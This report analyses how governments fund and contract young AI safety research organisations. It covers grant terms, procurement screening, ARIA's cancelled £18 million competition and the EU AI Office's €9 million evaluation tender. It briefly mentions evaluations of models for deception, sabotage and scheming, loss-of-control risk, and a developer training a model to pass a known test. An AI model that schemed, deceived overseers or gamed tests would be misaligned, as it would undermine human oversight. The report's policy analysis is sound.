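# Government funding and procurement preferences for early-stage AI safety research organisations

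## The organisations and the forms of support

Governments support AI safety research by providing money, computing power and contracts to people who study how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Some of this support goes to universities and large companies, and some to small organisations that barely existed three years ago. In other fields, governments have long favoured small and young firms, with research grants that only such firms may apply for and contracts that large firms may not bid on. Some governments, including Britain's, have begun to relax procurement rules for young AI companies. It is much less settled whether young AI safety groups should have an advantage over established firms, and in what form.

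AI safety research includes alignment, interpretability and evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Alignment is the effort to make advanced AI systems act as intended and without harmful side effects, roughly the British government's definition in Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. Interpretability research aims to explain a system's behaviour by examining its internal workings. A language model is a neural network, a large set of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody wrote down what each number does. Timaeus (2026), a research group with about 20 staff, develops mathematical methods for finding structure in these networks. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities test whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or deceive the people supervising it. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes a December 2025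 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for deception, sabotage and scheming (covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not give it). Apollo judged the model broadly comparable to other recent leading models.

### What a young group looks like

In this report, an early-stage AI safety group is a non-profit or company that mainly does AI safety research or tests AI systems, and is either less than about five years old or still without stable income. An established firm is an AI developer, consultancy, defence contractor or large technology company with steady revenue and a contracting record.

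Timaeus began in 2023 as a project that its founders expected to last six months. *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), by the grantmaking platform Manifund, describes its funding. The first $143,000 came from donors with delegated budgets on Manifund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund, gave a further $455,000 that autumn. In early 2024, Timaeus had enough money to last until October, was paying salaries well below the going rate in AI safety, and was short of computing power. In 2025 it received two grants, of $2 million and $1.5 million, from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

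In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new non-profit that combines Timaeus's researchers with others from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It has a $160 million grant, made up of a $108 million base and $52 million conditional on hiring and computing needs. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution is early-stage by age, so a rule that favoured applicants for their youth alone would favour it despite this funding, which is a good reason not to use age as a measure of need.

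Apollo Research, which was 18 months old in December 2024 (*Apollo 18-Month Update*, 2024), took another route and began under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives and administers money for a project without its own charity. Donors paid for the work, including Open Philanthropy, which gave an unrestricted grant of $2,178,700 (*Apollo Research General Support*). In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter names a public purpose alongside profit. Apollo Research (2026) gave growing demand for its tests as the reason, and thought a non-profit would struggle to meet that demand at scale. The company raised a first round from investors, bought its intellectual property from the non-profit at a price assessed by an outside firm, and kept some philanthropic support for governance and research.

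The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that it chose the non-profit form to insulate itself from market and government pressures. The Canadian and German governments are now set to provide it with up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026), which will test its insulation from government.

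FAR.AI, a non-profit founded in 2022, already works as a government contractor. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes a three-year contract with the European Commission on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI. FAR.AI leads the consortium, which includes two partners, SecureBio and SaferAI, and three subcontractors. The Commission receives threat models, tests for the risks they describe, and assessments of leading AI models. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports over $30 million in commitments for 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and others, and a plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30.

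Most young groups have far fewer resources, and the clearest difference is in their reserves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a much older non-profit, aims to hold two years' worth (MIRI, 2025). Apart Research, by contrast, once tried to raise $954,800, about a year's costs for eight staff, in 21 days, and said that it might otherwise have to close or shrink drastically (forum post, *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?*).

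Accounts and a contracting record are harder to obtain. A team that has worked under a fiscal sponsor may have no audited accounts in its own name, and when it becomes a company, it bids as a new legal entity even if its staff are the same. Public buyers who ask for three years of accounts and a list of similar contracts will reject such a bidder before reading its proposal.

Another form of support is access to frontier models, the most capable systems at a given time, which their developers control. Resolution expects that developers may refuse to share unreleased models with outside groups that have not invested heavily in security. It gives this as one reason for building a large organisation, which can spread the cost of security over many projects. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that meaningful outside testing requires evaluators to work inside the developer with the same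 access as an employee. A government can pay for a group's security, but developers can still refuse access unless the law requires them to grant it.

### The established competitors, and the universities

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the models, the computing power and many of the experienced researchers. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports OpenAI's view that developers are uniquely placed to do research that depends on large-scale computing and advanced models, but that outside teams can pursue ideas that fit no single company's plans. Resolution's founders say more bluntly that most safety research inside the developers has collapsed into too few bets. They are recruiting against those developers, which is a reason to discount their remark a little, but they and OpenAI agree on the main point.

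The main reason to prefer a young group over a developer is therefore its independence. A developer that tests its own model has a stake in the result, and one that would do safety research anyway may take public money without doing any more of it. Both points favour an older independent institute just as much as a young one.

Consultancies and defence contractors also compete with specialist groups. They do not build frontier models, but they have strong finances, security-cleared staff, experience with public buyers and professional bid writers. If such a firm wins because a specialist group could not show enough turnover, the buyer may have passed over the better researchers. A preference could correct for that. The case for one is weaker if the work is mostly routine, such as running a standard test on many systems, because reliability is then a large part of what the state is paying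 for.

Universities are a third type of applicant, distinct from young groups and established firms. They have stable income and long records, can carry a project through a late payment, and train the people other organisations hire. They also compete with those organisations for funding. The AI Safety Fund, a private fund that four AI developers and several philanthropic donors set up in 2023, chose 11 grantees from over 100 proposals in one round. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo Research, FAR.AI and SecureBio alongside the California Institute of Technology, the University of Toronto and Faculty AI, a British company that builds AI systems for clients. A preference for young groups in a call like that would reduce the chances of universities as well as companies.

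### The instruments

A grant is money for a project that the researcher proposes. If the idea fails after honest work, the state loses the money and the grantee owes no result. Grantees usually keep what they produce and may publish it. The state can demand mainly information. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund, open since March 2025, that pays £50,000 to £200,000 per project and requires regular meetings and progress reports against financial and other measures. Unlike a philanthropist's general-support grant, which funds an organisation, a government grant of this sort funds a project.

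Under a research contract, a public body specifies a problem and buys the result, as the European Commission does from FAR.AI. The contractor bears the risk that the work takes longer than planned if the price is fixed, and the buyer bears it if the contract reimburses costs. The parties negotiate whether the state takes the rights outright or leaves them with the contractor and keeps a licence to use the work. In either case, the state has more power than under a grant to insist on delivery, refuse poor work and withhold payment. This control requires someone in government who knows what to ask for.

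Three further instruments change who wins a contract but not its terms, including those on ownership and delivery. With a set-aside, only a named class of supplier, such as small firms, may compete. The state gives up whatever excluded firms would have offered and never learns what that was, because they do not bid. With a bid preference, everyone may compete, but the buyer discounts the favoured bidder's price when comparing bids. Suppose the discount is 10%, an established firm bids £100,000 and a young group bids £105,000. The buyer compares £100,000 with £94,500, picks the young group and pays it the full £105,000, so the preference has a visible cost of £5,000.

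Waiving turnover or track-record rules is a milder form of support. If a buyer requires annual turnover of twice the contract's value, a group with an income of £600,000 cannot bid for contracts above £300,000. With a waiver, the group can bid, and the buyer judges it like any other applicant. The waiver therefore removes a barrier more than it creates a preference in the strict sense, meaning a rule that gives young or small applicants an advantage over others. The state takes on more risk that its supplier will fail before finishing the work. It can limit the damage by splitting the work into stages and paying for each in turn, but it cannot then also pay generously in advance.

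Upfront payment changes the timing of support without affecting ownership, but timing can decide whether a group without reserves applies at all. The AI Security Institute pays its Challenge Fund grants monthly in arrears and considers advance payment only in exceptional cases. On a £200,000 project that runs for ten months, the grantee has to cover the first month's £20,000 itself, and more if the paperwork is slow. If the state pays early, it covers those expenses instead, but it may lose the money if the group collapses. It can demand a bank guarantee in return, but a group that could obtain one would probably not need the advance.

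Free computing power is support in kind. The state pays for the machines, but the group still has to pay its staff. The group normally keeps its results, though the state can cap its use, ask for reports and restrict what runs on the hardware. The UK's Alignment Project, a research fund created by the AI Security Institute, offers computing power along with grants. Canada has a separate C$300 million fund to subsidise computing power, but only for-profit companies may apply, according to Bennett Jones' *Canada's AI Efforts in 2025*. The British Challenge Fund admits academic and non-profit bodies. On those terms, FAR.AI, as a non-profit, is eligible for the Challenge Fund but not the Canadian fund, while Apollo in its new form is not eligible for the Challenge Fund. Legal form can thus exclude a safety group before a funder considers its age or competence. A group with free computing power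 also still needs the developer's permission to access a closed model.

With public equity, the state buys shares in a company. The company owns the research, while the state shares the risk of failure with the other owners and has a shareholder's rights to information, votes and a part of any profit. Non-profits have no shares to sell, so the state could use this instrument to fund Apollo but not FAR.AI, LawZero or Resolution. Apollo also limits investors' influence by reserving board seats for directors who are independent of its funders and may put the mission first. A government that regulates AI would also have to consider the implications of owning part of a firm whose customers it regulates.

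### What public money adds and what it displaces

Additionality is the research that would not have happened without public support. Suppose a group already has enough money from donors to build one test. If it receives a grant and builds a second, the second test is additional, but if it builds only the first and saves the extra money, no research is additional. Often part of the gain is that research starts sooner. The founder of Timaeus told Manifund that the group's first grant let it start months earlier. The AI Security Institute asks applicants to propose research that would not otherwise occur, but applicants have every reason to claim this and officials have few ways to check.

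Crowding out is the fall in private funding that public funding causes. Suppose that a donor means to give a group £100,000, hears that a ministry has just awarded it £100,000, and gives £40,000 instead. The group ends up with £140,000, so £60,000 of the public money has replaced private money. The field loses nothing if the donor gives that £60,000 to another safety group. Private funders already seem to react to one another in this way. Manifund describes funders who each wait for somebody else to pay, and a commenter there recalled reading that grantmakers at the Survival and Flourishing Fund were less likely to back a project if they expected Coefficient Giving to do so. The commenter's account is second-hand and concerns only private money, but a government grant could plausibly have the same effect. The opposite effect, crowding in, occurs when a public award persuades a donor or investor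 that a group is worth backing.

Input displacement occurs when a funded project draws researchers, computing power or model access away from other work. It can happen even if all the money is new. For example, a grant that lets a young group hire an evaluator from a university leaves the university with one fewer. Resolution's founders concede that experienced researchers are scarce and that their own hiring may add to the shortage. Their organisation is an example of displacement, because a private grant pays for people who had until then worked on alignment for the British government. These people may well get more done at Resolution, but the field gains only that improvement, plus whatever their replacements achieve.

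### Three separate questions

Whether the state should pay for safety research depends on what developers and donors would leave undone, and on how much of the public money would displace theirs. Whether it should favour young organisations is a separate question, which depends on whether the same £1 million would produce more research, or more trustworthy research, at a three-year-old non-profit than at a university, a consultancy or a developer. A government might decide to spend heavily on AI safety without giving newcomers any advantage. It might also decide against a larger budget but still drop a turnover rule that keeps good bidders out of the contracts it already awards.

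The choice between a grant and a contract depends on whether officials can specify what they want. An official who can specify a test can buy it through a contract. If nobody can yet say what a useful result would look like, as in much of alignment theory, a grant is the more natural choice, whatever the age of the recipient. The Commission's deal with FAR.AI shows that a government can hire a young group through a contract, but that award alone is not evidence of a rule favouring young organisations.

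## Public grants for AI safety research

British grant programmes for AI safety research have differed in how far they favour young groups. The AI Security Institute has run three, none of which gives young groups a preference. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a state agency that backs speculative research, reserved £18 million for a single new non-profit, but cancelled the competition before choosing a winner.

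### The Institute's smaller grants

The Systemic Safety Grants were the UK AI Security Institute's first grant scheme. They funded research on protecting the hospitals, markets, transport networks and workplaces that use AI, more than research on the models themselves. According to the Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to a shortlist of 82, which an expert panel then assessed. The Institute chose 20 projects, no more than one in fifteen of the applications. Each received a seed grant of up to £200,000, for a total of at most £4 million.

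Universities led 17 of the 20 projects. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, led one, and so did the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety. The only company to lead a project was Newton's Tree, whose project was on language models in clinical care. A few other businesses took part as partners, including Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics, which joined King's College London in a project on workforce skills for AI-controlled machinery. No specialist AI safety group, such as Apollo Research or FAR.AI, led a project.

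The subjects partly explain this. They include disinformation during security incidents, AI risk training for union workers and the use of AI in judicial decisions, and the people who know most about these subjects tend to work in universities. The announcement does not break down the 300 applications by type of applicant, so specialist groups may have applied and lost, or hardly any may have applied.

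The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund offers universities and non-profits £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The Institute aims to shortlist applicants within two to four weeks. Those shortlisted have about two weeks to write a full proposal with help from one of its researchers, and the Institute decides within another four weeks. A non-profit could therefore have an answer in eight to ten weeks, which matters to a group with only a few months' funding. The Institute's grants page does not list the fund's total budget or its recipients.

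### The Alignment Project

The Institute's largest scheme is the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropic funders. In its press release, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the government promised grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, and venture capital from private investors. In February 2026 new partners brought the total to £27 million.

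Some of this money is private. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to a second release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers. Neither release gives the British state's share. OpenAI's contribution is not by itself evidence that public funding attracted private money ("crowding in"), since OpenAI might have given the same sum to outside researchers anyway.

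The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the Institute shortlisted 101 proposals and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects in 8 countries won funding. About one in thirteen applications succeeded, as did about six in ten of those shortlisted. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average award was about £450,000.

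The announcement describes three of the 60 projects. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in ordinary language that people can inspect. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of rules and incentives to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying a training method whose results should be easier to predict. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) lists four more projects that the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) supports, all led by professors at the universities of Toronto and Alberta.

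Of these seven projects, only LawZero's belongs to a young group. The ratio is a poor guide to the whole programme, because the Institute picked three of the seven to illustrate its range and the other four come through a single national partner. The announcement gives no count by type or age of organisation. LawZero's grant does show that a young non-profit could win in open competition with some of the world's best-known universities, although LawZero is not a typical newcomer, since its founder is a Turing Award winner.

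Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. The Institute's rules require it to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, and there is no evidence in the record that he was involved in the award. But the field is so small that an obvious choice of adviser can also have founded a leading candidate for funding. If a government reserved money for young specialist groups, it would have even fewer candidates to choose from, and such overlaps would probably become more common.

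The government promised a second round of the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* for summer 2026. By August the project had closed applications, with a notice that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026 and that the Institute expected to run "further academic grant programs". The notice gives no reason, but a lack of money is one possible explanation. In February the government described £27 million as the total available, with a second round still to come, but by August the Institute reported awarding over £27 million in the first round alone. If both accounts are right, the coalition had already awarded all the money it had announced.

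A university department that had planned to apply in the summer could probably wait, but a young group that had counted on the round might have had to find other money within weeks or lay off staff. If by "academic" the Institute means that only universities may apply to the next schemes, non-profits will lose this route, though it may be using the word loosely.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the Institute in October, more than four times the Alignment Project's total. The Treasury says the money is for testing new AI systems, research and developing technical standards, but its description does not mention grants to outside researchers. The Institute could still pass some of the money on, but a young group has no basis for planning on it. The same package includes £60 million for a procurement scheme that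 covers AI security and assurance, so companies may find more of the new money in contracts than in grants.

Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, which the article discloses is Transformer's main funder, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project started with more than that, £15 million (about $20 million), but Open Philanthropy, under its new name, has since granted $160 million to Resolution alone.

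### Terms that matter to a young group

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a set of answers to applicants, gives the fullest account of the Alignment Project's terms. The Institute had no preference between large teams and single researchers. One or two people could apply without an organisation, and the Institute might match them with a host to receive and manage the grant. The official notice, *The Alignment Project*, invited people who were only beginning to explore the field. Applicants still needed evidence that they had delivered relevant work before, and the Institute warned that approval was less likely without it. This requirement is milder than the fixed track-record rules of public procurement, but it also favours applicants with past work to show.

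The payment terms are harder on newcomers because grants are paid monthly in arrears, as at the Challenge Fund. A group with an average award of £450,000 over twelve months would have to spend £75,000 of its own money before its first payment if the Institute took a month to check its first report and release the money. The Institute also assesses financial viability and stops an application if the checks indicate instability, so an applicant without the reserves to cover the wait may be turned away. Apart Research could have failed such a check during its emergency appeal for funds.

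The check is defensible because if a group collapses halfway through, the state has paid for half a project, and a grant of this size will not rescue an organisation that has lost its other funding. But the Institute could avoid much of that risk by paying only a month or two in advance at a time.

Project length also favours applicants who already have staff. The Institute recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, and six to 24 months for the programme in general. It expected work to begin about two weeks after the agreement, though it was willing to discuss a later start. A university can reassign a researcher that quickly. A new group often has to recruit first, and few good researchers will leave a secure post for a six-month job. The grant also will not pay for staff training, because the Institute expects teams to have the necessary skills already.

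The Institute covers all eligible costs, including salaries and a share of rent, administration and computer systems. This is valuable to a group with no endowment or parent institution. Grantees own what they produce, but the Alignment Project receives a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. This might worry a young company that hopes to sell its methods, because the coalition includes several AI developers that could otherwise be its customers.

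Non-profits and universities receive grants, while companies may receive venture capital in exchange for shares. An application from Apollo Research in its new form as a company could therefore lead to a meeting with private investors. Apollo was able to find such investors without the government's help.

British subsidy law sets a further limit on any applicant that counts as an enterprise, meaning one that sells goods or services on a market. Such an applicant may be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over the past three financial years. The limit generally does not apply to universities and non-profits, but a research body that sells its products commercially may count as an enterprise. A non-profit that began selling tests of AI models in order to depend less on donors could therefore become ineligible for a grant.

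### ARIA's £18 million for a new non-profit

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, with a budget of £59 million, set out to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA originally intended to keep a powerful AI inside a secure facility and use it to build narrower systems, for instance to help run an energy network. Each narrower system would come with a computer-checkable proof that its behaviour met a stated specification. The programme's Technical Area 2 covered the machine learning this would require, and ARIA planned to entrust all of it to one organisation.

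ARIA published its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), on 25 June 2025. It offered a single grant of £18 million and barred for-profit companies and universities from hosting the work, because ARIA did not expect either to meet its standards for governance and security. This was in effect a strict set-aside that favoured a new legal entity, but not necessarily new people. An AI developer, an infrastructure company or a university could create an affiliated non-profit to host the work, provided it had a separate board and legal structure. The winner could therefore have been a legal entity only a few months old, backed by one of the world's largest technology companies.

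ARIA paid some teams to prepare full proposals before the second phase. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes a first phase with £1 million for up to five teams, each of which would spend three and a half months on its proposal. That is about £200,000 a team if five teams shared it equally. Anyone else could enter the second phase at their own expense.

An application could run to 50 pages, with up to 40 on the organisation's mission, legal form, board, security, recruitment and long-term finances. Applicants also had to show at least £3.6 million in pledges from other funders, conditional on ARIA's award. ARIA hoped to see letters from future employees who had agreed to join if the application succeeded. The deadline was 1 October 2025, and the winner was to start at the beginning of 2026 and finish by the end of 2027. In those two years it would have had to hire staff, build a secure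 facility and do the research.

ARIA stopped the selection close to the application deadline. It explained the decision on 28 November in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with the programme's director, David Dalrymple. He said that every frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he had expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought that AI developers would soon produce many of the capabilities the new organisation was meant to develop anyway, so a dedicated team seemed worth much less than when the programme began.

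Dalrymple told two colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose no winner. The agency's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed. ARIA turned instead to the programme's mathematical tools, which it wants to extend to software, hardware and systems of several AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a firewall with a proof that it works correctly, to protect infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

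ARIA anticipated that rapid AI progress could affect the research it funded. In its call, it asked applicants to predict how their measures of progress would develop over two years, allowing for general improvements in AI and assuming no slowdown. It also asked how they would use AI to speed up their own research. AI then advanced so quickly that ARIA changed its mind about whether it needed the applicants.

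This decision is easy to defend as a use of public money. ARIA had put about £1 million into proposals and avoided spending £18 million on work that its own director no longer thought worth the price. Many public bodies would have completed the selection because they had announced it. But the decision hurt the applicants, especially any team without first-phase funding. A founder who had persuaded donors to pledge £3.6 million and researchers to promise to leave their jobs would have had to release them all from those commitments. An established firm can absorb a failed bid like that, but a founder may have been living on savings and may not try again.

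ARIA's reasons are less convincing on governance. It had asked for a non-profit with an independent board because it considered these capabilities too important to leave to an organisation with weak governance or security. The same concern applies if commercial developers produce the capabilities instead, and ARIA does not address this in its explanation. A small British non-profit might well have had little influence over those developers anyway, and open tools that all of them can use may do more good. But that is as much an argument against the original plan as a response to faster progress.

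Dalrymple gave the value of the task as his reason and did not criticise the teams, so the case is not evidence against young organisations either. The problem was founding an organisation around one technical agenda through a process so slow that the agenda went out of date. The programme dated from 2024, and the new body would have started work in 2026. A grant to a group with a broader purpose would have been more robust, since the group could have changed direction as ARIA did. Resolution's private funding, agreed in weeks, is closer to that model. A government that funds an organisation on such terms has less control over what it gets and would probably find it harder to justify its choice to unsuccessful applicants.

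ARIA's ordinary project grants reached small organisations more successfully than the Systemic Safety Grants did. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects in mathematical theory. Universities host 16 of them, and the other six belong to two independent researchers, a company called Hashberg, and three small research organisations (the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience, Topos Research UK and the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification). Only one of the 20 Systemic Safety Grants went to a project led by a company, and none went to an independent researcher. The comparison is rough because the subjects differ and mathematicians need little equipment. Still, ARIA said it wanted applications from "individuals and teams", and small applicants won grants without a set-aside.

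### Canada, Australia and the United States

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, like its British counterpart, has put grant money into the Alignment Project. CIFAR, which runs the institute's research programme, has committed C$1 million. According to Brooks, the four Canadian projects each receive C$165,000 for one year (C$660,000 in total), with a possible second year, along with computing power and expert support. The researchers are working on guarantees for groups of interacting AI systems, corrective training, using simulated physics data to test how models learn, and failures too rare for ordinary testing to reveal.

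Three of the four project leaders already hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, so most of this money goes to people whom the same organisation supports. This is sensible because CIFAR knows their work and they can start at once, but a programme of this kind does little for new organisations. Canada also plans, jointly with Germany, to support LawZero, a young non-profit, with up to C$300 million, compared with C$1 million for this programme. It is planning that support without having a general rule that favours new organisations.

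Australia joined the Alignment Project in February 2026 through the AI Safety Institute in its industry department. The announcements do not include the size of its contribution or the names of the projects it supports.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation, which mostly funds university research, ran a programme on safe machine learning in 2023 that Open Philanthropy co-funded. It was an early example of the mix of public and philanthropic money that the Alignment Project later used. In July 2025, a week before Britain launched the Alignment Project, the White House called for similar funding, as Transformer noted. The call did not appropriate any money and included no figure for federal spending in 2026.

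### The losing applicants

These records list the winners and may eventually include what they published, but none has a comparison group. To estimate how much of the research would have happened anyway, we would also need to know what similar applicants did without the money. LawZero's award, for example, was probably no more than £1 million, and with the Canadian and German money in prospect, the organisation might well have found another way to pay for the same work. Without a grant, the university economists might have done their research more slowly or written about something else.

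The Institute shortlisted but did not fund 41 proposals for the Alignment Project and 62 for the Systemic Safety Grants. Reviewers had thought well of all of these, so the applicants resemble the winners more closely than the hundreds rejected at the first stage do. If the Institute kept the reviewers' assessments, it could get a better answer by comparing the publications, staff and other income of the lowest-rated winners and the highest-rated unfunded applicants after two or three years.

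Even this comparison would have problems. It would measure only the effect of the money, because the Institute's researchers also helped unsuccessful shortlisted applicants with their proposals. Some of those applicants will also have found funding elsewhere, which the Institute encouraged when it invited unsuccessful applicants from its two earlier schemes to apply to the Alignment Project. And if only a handful of the recipients are young groups, the sample will be too small to show whether a grant helps them more than it helps a university.

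## Government contracts for AI safety work

Governments award research grants mainly on the quality of the research, but when they buy research under a contract, they also consider whether the supplier can deliver. A supplier that cannot prove this may be rejected before anyone reads its proposal. Specialist AI safety groups have still won contracts from the European Commission and from the British and American governments. They bid for the Commission's contract as a consortium, and a British buyer awarded one contract without a competition. Britain is also trying a scheme that drops the usual financial tests, but only for start-ups and small firms registered there.

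### How public buyers screen suppliers

In a public tender, the buyer normally decides which suppliers are fit to do the work and then compares their bids on quality and price. A supplier must have no disqualifying problems, such as bankruptcy, unpaid taxes, fraud convictions or sanctions. It must also show that it can do the job, so the buyer may ask for a minimum annual turnover, cash reserves, similar contracts from recent years, insurance and, in sensitive fields, security-cleared staff.

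Suppose a ministry wants to know whether AI agents can break into computer networks, and offers £1.5 million over three years for the tests. It requires bidders to have an annual turnover of at least £1 million, twice the contract's yearly value, and two similar contracts from the past three years. A two-year-old group with eight researchers has published the best work on the subject. Its income is £700,000 a year, nearly all from donors, and it has completed one small contract. It meets neither requirement, so the ministry never scores its proposal. A large consultancy with no record in AI safety but many contracts in network security meets both, and may then try to hire the group's researchers.

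Security clearance is harder still for a newcomer. In Britain people cannot apply for it themselves and need a sponsor, typically a department or a contractor that already does classified work. A group without a contract may therefore be unable to get the clearance it needs to win one. Insurance is easier, because the Procurement Act 2023, which now governs most new British tenders, forbids buyers to insist on it before they award the contract. The Act also forbids them to demand audited accounts from companies that are not legally required to have an audit.

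Screening suppliers by turnover protects the ministry against one that collapses halfway through a contract, but turnover is only a rough guide to that risk. A non-profit that already holds a three-year grant may be safer than a company that had high turnover last year but has no orders for this year.

Buyers have some freedom in deciding what to require of bidders. EU financial rules normally limit the turnover that an EU institution may demand to twice the contract's yearly value, but it can ask for less. The EU's food safety agency, EFSA, warns in its *Guidance for tenderers* that each tender's specifications override the guide's general advice. A young group therefore has to read every set of specifications to learn whether it may bid, which is a burden for an organisation without a bid writer.

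Joining a consortium avoids much of this problem, because the members can usually combine their turnover and past contracts. If the eight researchers in the example bid with a testing company that has a turnover of £2 million and several similar contracts, the joint bid passes. A bidder can also rely on the capacity of an outside organisation, or work as a subcontractor on another bid. In the European Commission's *Call for tenders EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0095*, for chatbots about EU digital law, bidders declare that they meet the exclusion and selection criteria, and supply letters from subcontractors and from any organisation whose capacity they rely on.

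SamuelK (2025), who works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts, gives rules of thumb for bidders in the LessWrong post *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*. He thinks a group with fewer than 15 people needs a partner, one with 15 to 50 might manage alone, and one with more than 50 people and over three years of history can bid by itself. He says any bidder needs at least one significant past project, and that publications on AI help. These are a practitioner's impressions, and his company gains if more groups bid, although he offered his help for free.

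Consortia let young groups into public contracts, but often as junior members. Consortium members are commonly liable for one another's failures, so a financially strong partner will want control over the work and a share of the money to match. A small group that joins as a subcontractor has no direct relationship with the government and may not be able to cite the contract as its own in later bids.

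### The European AI Office's tender

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It may evaluate these models itself but needs outside help to do so. In 2025 it put out a tender called "Technical Assistance for AI Safety", worth €9.08 million and divided into six lots, or separate contracts. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reported that the money came from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology fund, and that bids were due on 25 August 2025.

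Five of the lots each cover one kind of risk and involve much the same work, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how a harm could occur, and sets thresholds at which the risk becomes serious. It builds tests for those scenarios, writes a standard procedure for assessing models and briefs the Office regularly on new developments. The sixth lot is for software to test AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, for instance by using a web browser.

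The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, adds that the new tests must be private to the Commission. This is sensible, since a developer could train its model to pass a test it has seen. But a young research group depends on publications for its reputation, and under this contract it may have to keep some of its best work secret. The contractor must also be ready to run harder studies on request, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous.

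SamuelK listed the budget of each lot. The table adds the organisations that announcements and press reports connect with them.

| Lot | Subject | Budget | Known participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (leader), SecureBio, SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | €2 million | Capgemini (leader), Wavestone, LNE |
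| 3 | Loss of control over AI systems | €1.8 million | Not identified |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI (subcontractor); leader not identified |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group, TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark |
| 6 | Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | Not identified |

Splitting the tender made it easier for smaller organisations to qualify. Lot 1 pays about €600,000 a year for three years, so under the normal EU limit the Commission could require bidders to have a yearly turnover of at most €1.2 million. If it had tendered all six lots as one three-year contract, the limit would have been about €6 million. FAR.AI, with over $30 million in commitments, could have met either requirement, but many smaller groups could have met only the lower one.

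The consortium for Lot 1 consists largely of specialists. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, SecureBio assesses biological threats and SaferAI models risks, while the subcontractors supply threat modelling, weapons expertise and test engineering. SecureBio (2026) plans to use its existing tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and to compare AI systems with human experts. A consultancy could have hired some of this expertise, but would have struggled to assemble all of it in the few weeks before the deadline.

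Established firms did better on the other lots whose participants are known. The French technology consultancy Capgemini leads the work on cyberattacks, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. The article does not give a lot number, but the subject matches Lot 2. Capgemini's partners are Wavestone, another consultancy, and LNE, France's national testing laboratory. Companies have sold network security tests for decades, so these firms had relevant experience to show, even if testing AI models for hacking skills is new.

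Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) lists partners on sociotechnical risks that include TNO, a large Dutch research organisation, and Algorithm Audit, a small Dutch non-profit. Academics from Leiden and Oxford also take part. Technopolis had already helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose AI, so it came to the tender with a record of work for the same buyer, a legitimate advantage that no newcomer can match.

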